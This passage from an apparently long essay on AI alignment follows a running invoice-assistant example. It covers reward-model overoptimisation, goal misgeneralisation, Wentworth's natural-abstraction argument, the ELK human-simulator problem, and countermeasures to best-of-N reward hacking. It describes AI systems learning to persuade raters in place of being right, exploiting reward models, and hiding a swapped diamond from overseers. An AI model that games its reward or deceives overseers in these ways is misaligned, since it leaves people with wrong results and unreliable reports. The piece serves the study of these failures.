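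Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a comparison called *contraction*, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. It works where courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so that each judge gets a similar mix of people. Suppose one judge releases 90 of her 100 defendants and a stricter colleague releases 80 of his. The algorithm ranks the lenient judge's 90 released defendants by predicted risk and "jails" the riskiest 10. That leaves 80 released, the same number as the stricter judge, and the court knows what each of them did, so nobody has to guess what a jailed person would have done. If 9 of the algorithm's 80 fail to return to court or commit a crime, compared with 12 of the stricter judge's, the algorithm chose better. The researchers tested the method on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice.

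*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) estimated the effects of letting an algorithm decide which defendants to jail. In its simulation, the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9 percent without more crime. When the algorithm released someone whom a judge had jailed, there was no record of what that person would have done if free, so the simulation estimated it from similar defendants whom judges had released.

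The question is still open. In a December 2025 PNAS commentary, *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D’Amour (2025) discusses new statistical methods by Ben-Michael and colleagues and explains that the data for judging a new system come from the decision system it is meant to improve. Ben-Michael and colleagues applied their methods to a risk score used in bail hearings. They found that its recommendations did not make judges' decisions on cash bail more accurate, and that the score alone generally did worse than the judges.

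Contraction is limited by the leniency of the most lenient judge. If every judge jails a certain kind of defendant, there is no overlap and no outcome to compare. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* suggests that the algorithm should learn from human experts' decisions where they are very confident, and from observed outcomes elsewhere. Trusting the experts where outcomes are missing may be sensible, but nobody can check it against outcomes. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that when a judge sees things the records lack, the data in general give only a range for an algorithm's performance. The paper obtains a single value by assuming the same conditions as in the invoice example, namely that the missing labels are missing at random given the recorded features, and that there is strict overlap, meaning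 that the chance of seeing a label never gets arbitrarily close to zero.

The invoice company is in a worse position than the courts. Different judges release different people, so their decisions supply at least some of the missing outcomes, but no accountant rates anything after spring. Having the assistant ask staff for help doesn't fully solve this. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) finds selective labels wherever earlier decisions screen people in or out. If the assistant consulted staff only about invoices it was unsure of, it would be screening too, and the invoices it was wrongly sure about would still get no rating.

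### How reward models do on unfamiliar text

None of this theory predicts how much accuracy a reward model will lose. The cleanest test would compare one reward model's choices with human choices, first on familiar material and then on unfamiliar material. reWordBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, approximates this test by rewriting prompts and answers in ways that should not affect which answer is better. Leading reward models lost substantial accuracy after even minor rewrites, and in some cases did clearly worse than chance.

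How well a reward model predicts ratings for new kinds of cases depends partly on how developers build it. An *explicit* reward model computes a score from a language model's internal representation of the answer. An *implicit* one uses the probability that the language model assigns to the answer's words. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compares models of both types, built from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model and trained on the same preference data. The implicit models did worse than the explicit ones when the wording of the answers changed, but about as well or better when the subject changed. A developer who tests a reward model only on new subjects could therefore miss a weakness on new wording.

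Other comparisons vary the model as well as the data. *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports how often several reward models match recorded human preferences. On HH-RLHF, a collection of human judgements about helpful and harmless answers, a model trained on that collection matches the recorded preference 74.6 percent of the time, compared with 65.0 percent for Eurus-RM-7b, a general-purpose reward model. The gap is large, given that random guessing would match 50 percent of the time, but the two models also differ in design, so unfamiliar data may not explain all of it.

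Reward models score about 20 points lower on *RewardBench 2* (2025) than on the first RewardBench, but the new prompts, written by people, may not be the only reason. The newer test also generally asks for the best of four answers instead of the better of two, so a guess is right 25 percent of the time rather than 50 percent. *RewardBench 2* compares nine tests of reward models, including itself, and only two use previously unseen prompts. High scores on the other seven are weaker evidence of how reward models will perform on new users' questions.

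*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) makes a more direct comparison, using language models rather than reward models. For each of three natural ways in which users' prompts vary, it trains a model on one set of prompts and tests it on another, comparing its answers with those of an "oracle" model trained on prompts like the test ones. The first model lost 73 percent of these comparisons on average, and the pattern held across model families and sizes. This matters most for an assistant deployed as a policy alone, without a reward model.

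## Which concept a system learns from the ratings

How a system treats an unfamiliar invoice depends on which concept it learned from the ratings, and one set of ratings usually fits several concepts. The accountants' spring scores fit four about equally well: whether a decision benefited the company, whether an accountant would have endorsed it after checking the facts, whether it looked right on the screen, and whether the rating software stored a high number for it. In spring, a decision that met one of these criteria nearly always met the others.

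The table shows the score each concept implies for paying each of five invoices. The spring ratings covered many routine invoices and duplicates, but few or none of the other kinds.

| Invoice | Benefits the company | Endorsed after checking | Looks right on the screen | Number stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, matches its order | High | High | High | High |
| Duplicate of a paid invoice | Low | Low | Low | Low |
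| Forged purchase order | Low | Low | High | High |
| Fee for a plan to outsource the accounts department | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Correct invoice for over €1 million | High | High | High | Low |

The forged order is a perfect copy, so an accountant would have to call the purchasing department to find out that nobody placed it. The company did commission the outsourcing plan and gets a discount for paying promptly, but the accountants would rather hold that invoice, even if they knew all the facts. A bug makes the software store a 0 for payments above €1 million.

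Rating more invoices doesn't necessarily help. If the company rated a random sample of autumn invoices, it would satisfy the missing-data conditions for every kind of invoice. But the accountants would see the forged order, find that it matched the invoice and give the payment a 9. A predictor that estimated 9 for the next forgery would be right about the rating, and the company would still lose the money.

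Feedback from real people can have a similar effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI systems given feedback on their answers learned to persuade the people judging them, but did not get more answers right. The report calls this *goal misspecification*, because the goal people gave the system was an imperfect proxy for what they wanted. When a model draws the wrong general lesson from its training data, the report calls it *goal misgeneralisation*. If the accountants gave 9s to forged orders in spring and the assistant learned to pay them, the ratings were at fault, and this was misspecification. It was misgeneralisation if the assistant learned "looks right" even though there were no forged orders in spring and every rating was correct.

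### Wentworth's window

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues in *Alignment By Default* that a system might learn what people really value even from poor ratings. He starts with a model trained only to predict, before anyone gives it feedback. A model can predict well without representing things simply. For example, a simulation of every molecule in a forest would predict the forest perfectly, but nobody could easily find the trees in it. Neural networks trained for prediction, however, often have a simple internal representation of a tree, sometimes a single neuron. Wentworth thinks this is because "tree" is a *natural abstraction*, a summary that keeps the information relevant far from the tree and drops details such as bark patterns. He thinks "human" is another, and that people have values in roughly the way trees have branching patterns. He gives about a 70 percent chance that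 a broad class of predictive systems end up with a simple representation of human values.

Developers then train the system on ratings. The ratings are only a proxy for values, but a model of values that the system already has predicts them fairly well, so using that model may be the easiest way to score well. Wentworth describes this as using a model of human values "as a proxy for our proxy". For this to work, the ratings must be good enough to point to values, but too poor for training to lead the system to a model of the rating process, which would predict them even better. He adds that this window "may not even exist".

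If the system has a simple representation of values, he puts the chance of success by this route at 10 to 20 percent. His overall estimate is about 10 percent in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. He expects most training objectives to be such poor proxies that a little data can distinguish them from real values. Developers could try many objectives and keep the systems that seem to behave well, but this would select for the appearance of good behavior. He thinks the resulting deception, intended or not, is the main way the plan would fail.

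Wentworth doesn't calculate the window's width, but a rough calculation shows how larger and cleaner sets of ratings would change it. One way to compare two explanations of the same data is to add each one's length in bits to the number of bits needed to record its errors. Training a neural network doesn't follow this rule exactly, so the figures indicate only the direction of the change.

Suppose that 20 of the 10,000 spring ratings are high scores for paying forged orders, and that accountants also slip at random on one rating in ten. On a forged order, "benefits the company" gives a high score a probability of 0.1, and "looks right" gives it 0.9. Each forgery therefore favours "looks right" by

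$$\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.1}\approx 3.2\ \text{bits},$$

and all 20 favour it by about 63 bits. If it takes 1,000 more bits to describe what fools an accountant than to point to a ready-made concept of benefit, "benefits the company" is still the shorter explanation. With a million ratings and the same rate of forgery, there are 2,000 forgeries, worth about 6,300 bits, and "looks right" wins. The two explanations draw level at about 158,000 ratings.

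The effect of cleaner ratings depends on which errors the company removes. If it cuts random slips to one in a hundred, each forgery stands out more and is worth 6.6 bits, so the explanations are tied after only about 75,000 ratings. If it also catches more forgeries, so that the accountants wrongly approve one in 50,000 decisions instead of one in 500, a million ratings contain only 20 such mistakes, worth 133 bits. The company would therefore gain more from looking for the mistakes that all its accountants make than from collecting more ratings of the same quality.

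The 1,000 bits is the least certain figure. Human writing contains a great deal about fraud, flattery and honest mistakes, so a language model trained on it may already have a concept of what fools an accountant that is as readily available as its concept of benefit. The number of extra bits needed would then be close to zero, and a handful of forgeries would close the window.

### The human simulator

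Removing every mistake from the ratings still wouldn't settle which concept the system learns. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary AI system that runs a vault to protect a diamond. A network predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, people judge some of the predicted videos, and the system picks actions whose video should look good to them. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might swap the diamond for a fake. The video would look fine, but to predict it correctly, the network must have represented the swap somewhere in its calculations, and the problem is to get that information out.

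Suppose engineers add a *reporter*, a part of the network that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train it on easy cases, where people can tell the right answer from the video. Two kinds of reporter would do equally well on these cases. A *direct translator* converts the network's internal picture into human terms, so after the swap it answers that the diamond is gone. A *human simulator* computes what a person would conclude from the video, so it answers that the diamond is still there.

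If the people who label the easy cases make mistakes, the human simulator copies the mistakes and fits the labels better than the other reporter. If they make none, both reporters fit perfectly, and the result depends on which one gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, happens to find.

Harder training cases could rule out some wrong concepts, but not all. A person could operate the vault, try to fool a colleague who watches the video, and then supply the true answers. A simulation of the colleague would get these cases wrong, but a simulation of someone who checks for every trick a human could think of would get them right. That simulation would still miss a trick that relied on physics unknown to humans. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but even then gradient descent might learn faster than people.

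Another remedy is to change the training to favour the direct translator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss a bonus for reporters whose answers vary more with the network's internal state. A human simulator could get the bonus by using that state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that fit the video.

These arguments are counterexamples. Christiano, Cotra and Xu want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject a method as soon as they find one plausible story in which it fails. The stories show that either reporter could perform excellently on cases people can judge. In the invoice example, checking the predictor against ratings of ordinary invoices doesn't test what it would do with a perfect forgery. The stories don't show that trained networks usually turn into human simulators.

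### Yudkowsky's objection and Christiano's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of advanced AI, has raised two objections to learning from human labels, one of which concerns mistakes in the labels. He argues that the best predictor of the labels in a training set will always include a model of the person who supplied them, because that person's judgement and errors produced the labels. According to Christiano, Cotra and Xu, he seems tentatively hopeful about handling this problem in current systems but expects trouble with sufficiently powerful ones.

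They are more hopeful. Training could penalise an answer only when people are sure that another is better, so the system would have fewer arbitrary human judgements to imitate. An AI critic could point out how a person might be wrong, so people would decline to judge doubtful cases. A network that learned from fewer examples would also tolerate a higher error rate. If it needed only 10,000 examples to learn the honest reporter, they say, it could clearly tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000. The accountants missed 20 forgeries in 10,000 ratings, which is far above that rate.

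Yudkowsky's other objection is that a predictor may learn a rule that fits past approval but gives absurd results for new actions. He was responding to Christiano's Arbital post about systems that, like Arthur, go by what their user would approve of, do or prefer in the short term. Christiano had argued that such systems tolerate errors well. In his view, even someone with the vaguest understanding of people would guess that they don't approve of being killed. A system with a roughly correct understanding of human preferences would ask the user what to do and avoid manipulating them, which would eventually lead it to the right behaviour. Christiano compared the right behaviour to a point inside a massive crater of "good enough" behaviours, so a designer only has to land somewhere in the crater.

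Christiano reports the objection that the predictor might learn that people approve of whatever maximises expected utility, for some notion of utility that isn't quite theirs. It might then favour an action that kills its users because that action scores highest by that measure. In a less extreme case, the invoice company's predictor might learn that accountants approve of whatever saves the most money, since every saving in spring came from catching a duplicate or claiming a discount. In autumn, the largest saving might come from never paying a small supplier that can't afford to sue.

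Christiano was "not impressed". He wrote that a human would find this a comically bad prediction of what people approve of, so the question is how hard it would be for a system to notice that the prediction is bad, or at least uncertain. He allowed that the error may seem so obvious only because we are humans predicting other humans. Ryan Carey, another commenter, thought the robustness claim was true for actions similar to those people normally take, but expected problems from a system that searches for the highest-scoring action.

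Christiano's reply seems strong when the bad action is blatant. Any predictor built on a modern language model was trained on enough text to predict that accountants would object to cheating a small supplier. The reply doesn't help with the forged order, because the forgery would fool the accountants and a high predicted rating is therefore correct. A better predictor is less likely to predict approval for blatant cheating, but it is also better at predicting which forgeries the accountants will miss.

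### Coins and cheese

Experiments with small game-playing agents show that an agent can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so going right and getting the coin earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

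A success rate alone may not show which concept a system has learned. In *CoinRun* (2023), a crude program that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got the moved coin in 55.50 percent of levels by bumping into it. A standard agent's rate of 59.13 percent, which might look like partial success, was only slightly higher.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels greatly improved the result. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20 percent of the level during training was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

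Without such variety, the outcome depends on which features the network learns most easily, which is hard to predict. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, following colour rather than shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found that shape usually mattered more than colour. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, some on one target and some on two in succession, and tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects.

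The agents chose consistently between unfamiliar objects. In about 90 percent of the pairs they had held back, Brown and Young could use a single score for each object to predict which one an agent would choose more often. The agents also kept preferences from their first target after training on the second. These maze experiments can't show whether language models behave similarly. If they do, the concept a model learns from ratings could depend on its training before the ratings.

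The evidence from language models is thin. A review from October 2026, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), found a single weak positive result for goal misgeneralisation in general-purpose AI. The behaviour in question might only have been random or inconsistent, and the review judged the property itself poorly defined. (Researchers have measured reward-seeking in language models more directly.)

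### Training on the cases that separate two goals

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, turned the coin problem into mathematics and tested a way to prevent it. They compare a true goal, such as reaching the cheese in a maze, with a proxy goal, such as reaching the corner where the cheese usually is. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. It is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than $C$ short of the best possible return on the true goal. (The return is the total reward, with later rewards counting for less.)

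A *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift* occurs when C-distinguishing levels make up a share $\alpha$ of training and a larger share $\beta$ of deployment, and all other levels are non-distinguishing. The shift is worrying when $\alpha$ is near 0 and $\beta$ is near 1.

Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and 1 percent of training levels are distinguishing. A policy that always pursues the proxy goal loses nothing on the other 99 percent and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average return is within 0.01 of the best possible. If training can stop anywhere within 0.02 of the best return, it can stop at this policy. In deployment, the policy can fall more than $\beta C$ short of the best return. The general theorem is that ordinary training allows this failure whenever $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is how far short of the best return training may stop. The theorem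 doesn't show that training will produce such a policy.

The alternative is to train against an adversary that chooses the levels. The adversary looks for high *regret*, the gap between the best possible return and the return the policy gets:

$$G^R(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta).$$

Here $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ on level $\theta$ under the true goal $R$. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary keeps choosing those levels until the mouse goes to the cheese. One policy could be best on every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is at most $\varepsilon$ is therefore within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on any mix of levels the adversary could have chosen, including the mix in deployment.

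Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three grid-world games. The cheese was usually in the corner of a maze in the first game and on a dish in the second. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests. Training levels had few keys and many chests, so collecting every key worked well, but deployment levels had many keys and few chests. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and also trained systems on no distinguishing levels and on only distinguishing levels.

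Agents given ordinary training on randomly drawn levels pursued the wrong goal in the corner and key games until about 10 percent of levels were distinguishing. In the dish game, 1 percent was enough. In the corner game, every regret-based method worked at 1 percent, and some worked with less. The best method combined an adversary that could edit levels with exact calculations of regret. It worked in all three games even when only one training level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

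However, exact regret is usually unavailable. In the key game, the same adversary did worse than ordinary training when it had to use past attempts to estimate the best possible return. When training contained no distinguishing levels, the method worked only if the adversary's edits could create them.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward reliably favours the true goal on distinguishing levels, though they note that in practice the reward may be wrong in such unusual cases. For the invoice company, the assumption fails in the cases where it is needed. If the company used ratings as the reward, paying a forged order would earn a 9. An adversary that selects invoices with a large gap between the score earned and the best possible score would find almost no gap there and would select other invoices.

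After the researchers move the coin in CoinRun, they can watch the agent run past it, count the misses and train again. When the assistant pays a forged order in deployment, nobody scores the payment, and an accountant would have given it a 9. The loss may be discovered only if someone audits the account or asks the purchasing department about the order.

*CoinRun* also tested an agent that kept learning in the test levels without any reward information. This agent turned back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent got stuck. The researchers could tell this was an improvement because they could see the coin. If the invoice assistant changed its behaviour after deployment without new ratings, the company would need other evidence, such as an audit, to tell whether the change was an improvement.

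## Choosing actions by their predicted rating

Even a predictor that has learned the right concept makes errors, and when a system always takes the action with the highest predicted rating, those errors partly determine which action is chosen. With only three options per invoice, this effect is limited. But suppose the company also lets the assistant answer suppliers who dispute a payment. The assistant drafts many replies, the approval predictor scores them, and the assistant sends the one with the highest score. Engineers call this *best-of-N* sampling, where N is the number of drafts.

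### Why the winner looks too good

Put the ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, so that 0.1 is one of the accountants' ten points. Suppose the accountants would give every draft 0.6, and the predictor's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. For any one draft, the predictor is right on average. But because the drafts are equally good, the one with the highest score is simply the one with the largest error. The average overrating of the winner $a^*$ is

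$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat r(a^*)-r(a^*)\right]=\sigma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{i\le N}Z_i\right],$$

where $r$ is the true rating, $\hat r$ the predicted one, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the errors, and each $Z_i$ an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. The largest of 16 draws averages 1.77, so the best of 16 drafts is overrated by about 0.18. The largest of 1,000 averages 3.24, which gives about 0.32.

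*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and showed that it can substantially disappoint people who choose between projects by their estimated value. The effect is weaker when one option is clearly best. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three options and estimation errors with a standard deviation of 1. The expected disappointment is 0.85 if the options are equally good, 0.54 if each is better than the next by 1, and 0.07 if each is better by 3.

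In the example with equal drafts, the company loses nothing except an accurate forecast. If the drafts differ in quality, a high score is evidence of both a good draft and a large error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that when true quality and error are independent and normal, the real share of a draft's apparent advantage is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})+\operatorname{Var}(\text{error})}.$$

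If the drafts' true ratings and the prediction errors both have a standard deviation of 0.1, half of the chosen draft's predicted advantage is real. The best of 16 drafts is then predicted to be 0.25 better than average but is actually 0.12 better, and the best of 100 is predicted to be 0.35 better but is actually 0.18 better. Searching more drafts widens the gap between predicted and actual ratings, but it still produces better replies.

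Correlated errors can make the problem milder or much worse. An error about the supplier may raise the scores of all the drafts for that dispute equally, which doesn't change which draft wins. When any two drafts' errors have correlation $\rho$, selection overrates the winner by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ times as much as it would with uncorrelated errors. A correlation of 0.75 halves the overestimate, to about 0.09 for 16 drafts and 0.16 for 1,000.

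The dangerous errors are those the predictor makes about a whole kind of action. Suppose one draft in 1,000 promises to pay the disputed sum the same day. The accountants would rate that promise 0, but none came up in spring, and the predictor rates it 1 because it reads as unusually helpful. The other drafts are as before. Such a promise appears in 1.6 percent of batches of 16 drafts and 63 percent of batches of 1,000, and when it appears, the assistant nearly always sends it. The average true rating of the reply sent is about 0.59 with 16 drafts and about 0.23 with 1,000. A test on randomly chosen drafts would hardly reveal the problem, because the predictor's root-mean-square error rises only from 0.100 to 0.105.

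In the worst case, the loss grows much faster with N than in the normal example. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs cases in which the gap between best-of-N and the best policy grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt N$ times the reward model's error.

### Searching while acting, or optimising beforehand

If the company ships the predictor with the assistant, every dispute starts a new search for actions the predictor rates highly. Once ratings stop, nobody corrects the predictor, but the search can still intensify. An engineer with a faster computer might raise N from 16 to 1,000 and see the average predicted rating improve, which would look like progress. She could easily reverse the change by lowering N.

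If the company ships only a policy, optimisation against the predictor stops at deployment. A policy that learned to promise same-day payment will keep doing so, but it won't get better at finding the predictor's errors, because it no longer receives the predictor's scores. Optimisation resumes if the company trains the policy further against the spring predictor. A policy can also search for errors during use if it receives scores. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* warns that a language model can exploit an evaluator's feedback over several turns of a conversation, without any change to its weights.

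Developers can avoid building a separate reward model, but this doesn't avoid the problem. *Direct preference optimization* and similar methods train a policy on people's comparisons by making preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones. In 2024, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three such methods on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge. As the policies moved away from their starting point, their summaries generally improved and then got worse. Policies with loose limits on this movement did best after only a quarter of the training data. The researchers' explanation is that a finite set of comparisons leaves many policies equally acceptable, including some that favour answers unlike any in the data. (The largest model showed little or no decline under one of the methods.)

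### Atari agents and a frozen reward model

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) shows what happens when optimisation continues after the ratings stop. The researchers trained agents on nine games, using expert demonstrations and comparisons of clips less than two seconds long. In most runs, a program made the comparisons using the game's real score, which the agent never saw. The reward model and the agent normally trained together, with up to 6,800 comparisons spread over the run.

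Ibarz and colleagues then froze the reward model from the best run of each game and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained with fresh comparisons, even though a finished reward model should have made learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse. Its predicted reward rose while its true score collapsed, because it had found behaviours that the reward model overrated. With fresh comparisons, the rater could mark such behaviour down once it became common, so the drops in performance were temporary.

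Before the reward models were frozen, they had been updated with fresh comparisons throughout one agent's training. Those updates kept that agent behaving as intended, but they didn't protect the frozen models against a new agent trained from scratch. A company that trains a new assistant against an old predictor would be taking the same risk.

### How much optimisation a reward model can take

Gao and colleagues measured this decline in language models. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against each proxy, by best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

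They measured the amount of optimisation by $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, where the divergence is between the optimised policy and the initial one. For best-of-N, the divergence is $\ln N-(N-1)/N$, which is 1.8 for 16 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. The gain in gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d),$$

with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fitted separately for each method. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. If $\alpha$ were 0.8 and $\beta$ 0.2, the peak would come at $d=2$, or about 150 answers, and drawing more would make the chosen answer worse. The researchers settled on the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to N = 60,000.

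Gao and colleagues attribute most of the eventual decline, the $\beta$ term, to answers unlike the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy might keep giving longer answers higher scores after the extra length stops helping. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. A larger policy gained less from the optimisation but didn't overoptimise more. The experiment doesn't cover mistakes in the ratings themselves, such as the accountants' approval of forged orders, because it treated the gold model's score as correct by definition. The researchers also warn that their formulas may fail for systems that can deliberately manipulate the proxy.

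Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the number of ratings to the calculation. They model the true rewards of possible answers as independent normal draws with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a developer has $M$ comparisons and allows a divergence of at most $K$, the gain in true reward is at most about

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ln(pM)\}},$$

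where $p$ is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. When ratings stop, $M$ stops growing and so does the second limit. The advice is to set $K$ near $\ln(pM)$, since a larger $K$ risks overoptimisation. With 10,000 comparisons and $p=0.01$, that is 4.6, roughly the divergence of best-of-270. A hundred times as many comparisons would raise the ceiling by only 41 percent.

In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied up to 300,000 comparisons. The highest true reward the smallest proxy could reach grew almost exactly with $\sqrt{\ln M}$. $\ln M$ fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. Nobody has tested either on human ratings.

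### Robots that search before they move

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, studied a system that compares possible actions before taking one. Their policy controlled a simulated robot arm and proposed up to 75 short movements at a time. A second simulator predicted the result of each movement, and a fixed rule scored it for safety and progress. The researchers put known errors into the second simulator, such as random shifts of about 10 centimetres in the predicted positions of objects, but did not change the robot's actual surroundings. The scores do not come from human ratings, but the selection works in the same way.

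Search still helped on average over 60 tasks. Going from one candidate to 75 raised safe completions from 43.8 to 47.0 percent with the faulty simulators, and to 49.8 percent with an accurate one. But more search made some tasks worse. In the hardest group of tasks near simulated human hands, going from 30 candidates to 75 with one kind of error cut safe completions from 82 to 70 percent and raised safety rule violations from 10 to 18 percent. Success at handing over a soda fell from 50 percent with five candidates to 10 percent with 75, though the robot made only ten attempts at each setting.

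A safety filter didn't solve this. In one test, Khattar and colleagues discarded every movement that the simulator predicted would be unsafe. The robot would still pick an unsafe movement at 95 decisions when it chose among five candidates, and at 161 when it chose among 75. The simulator had wrongly predicted that these movements were safe, so no filter based on its predictions could have caught them.

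*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that true reward inevitably rises and then falls under a broad class of such selection methods. This can't hold for every kind of error, since true reward keeps rising when the errors are independent and normal. But when true reward does peak, the predicted ratings don't show it, because they keep rising.

### Countermeasures after the ratings stop

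Collecting fresh ratings during training is the most direct remedy, and it depends most on raters. Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing reinforcement learning into $k$ rounds, and training a new reward model on fresh ratings for each, increases the final gain by $\beta d\ln k$, or about $2.3\beta d$ for ten rounds. The estimate assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round, and retraining doesn't reverse the reduction in the $\alpha$ term caused by random noise. Developers can't run further rounds once the ratings stop, and the Atari result suggests that past rounds give little protection against a new agent.

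An *ensemble* needs no new ratings, only the computing power to train and run several predictors. If the company averaged five predictors with independent errors, the standard deviation of the error would fall from 0.1 to 0.045, and the best of 1,000 equally good drafts would be overrated by 0.14 instead of 0.32. But all five would be trained on the same accountants' ratings. If half of each predictor's error variance were common to all five, the overrating would be 0.25, and adding more predictors could not bring it below 0.23. If all five overrate same-day promises, averaging them won't remove that error. Aouad and colleagues cite two earlier studies of ensembles. One, by Eisenstein and colleagues, concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

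A *pessimistic* estimate lowers a predicted rating according to how uncertain it is. If a familiar reply scores 0.80 with a standard error of 0.03 and an odd one scores 0.90 with a standard error of 0.15, subtracting one standard error gives 0.77 and 0.75, so the system chooses the familiar reply. Smith and Winkler propose a similar remedy, which uses Bayesian methods to move each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand. If all the estimates are equally uncertain and start from the same expectation, this corrects the predicted ratings without changing which reply the system chooses.

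Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measure uncertainty without any ratings. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. The network's error is larger on unusual answers, so they subtract a multiple of that error from the reward. They trained the network only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested it on GSM8K and two harder sets. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best N and at N = 512.

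| Problems | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

This method can still be used after ratings stop, because it needs only prompts and the model's own answers. But on the two unfamiliar sets, ignoring the reward model altogether worked best. An engineer would need some correct answers or new ratings to discover this and to set the size of the penalty. The method also penalises what is unusual, so it would not penalise a forged order that looks like every other order.

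Limiting how far a system departs from a reference policy also requires no ratings. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a penalty on divergence acted like stopping training early. It didn't give a better true score at the same divergence, though they caution that this may depend on the training settings. The method in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* keeps selection close to the base model. According to Yu and colleagues, it prevents the decline at large N but is so conservative that it seldom beats best-of-N with a well-chosen N.

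A gentler version picks a candidate at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be chosen. Khattar and colleagues found that this raised safe completions from 47.8 to 52.2 percent for one kind of simulator error, but no single degree of randomness was best for every kind. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proposes a variant of best-of-N that provably eliminates reward hacking, as measured by how often the chosen answer beats another in a comparison. That measure counts a disastrous reply and a slightly clumsy one equally, as one loss each.

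A limit on divergence can also allow the optimised policy to often take harmful actions that the reference policy rarely takes. Suppose the reference policy promises same-day payment in one reply out of 1,000. Under the limit of 4.6 calculated earlier, the optimised policy could make that promise in about three disputes out of four. The reference policy also gets out of date. The spring assistant paid matching invoices to new bank accounts. The finance director has since banned those payments, so a limit that keeps the assistant close to its spring behaviour also keeps it close to making them.

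## When the system's actions change what people would approve

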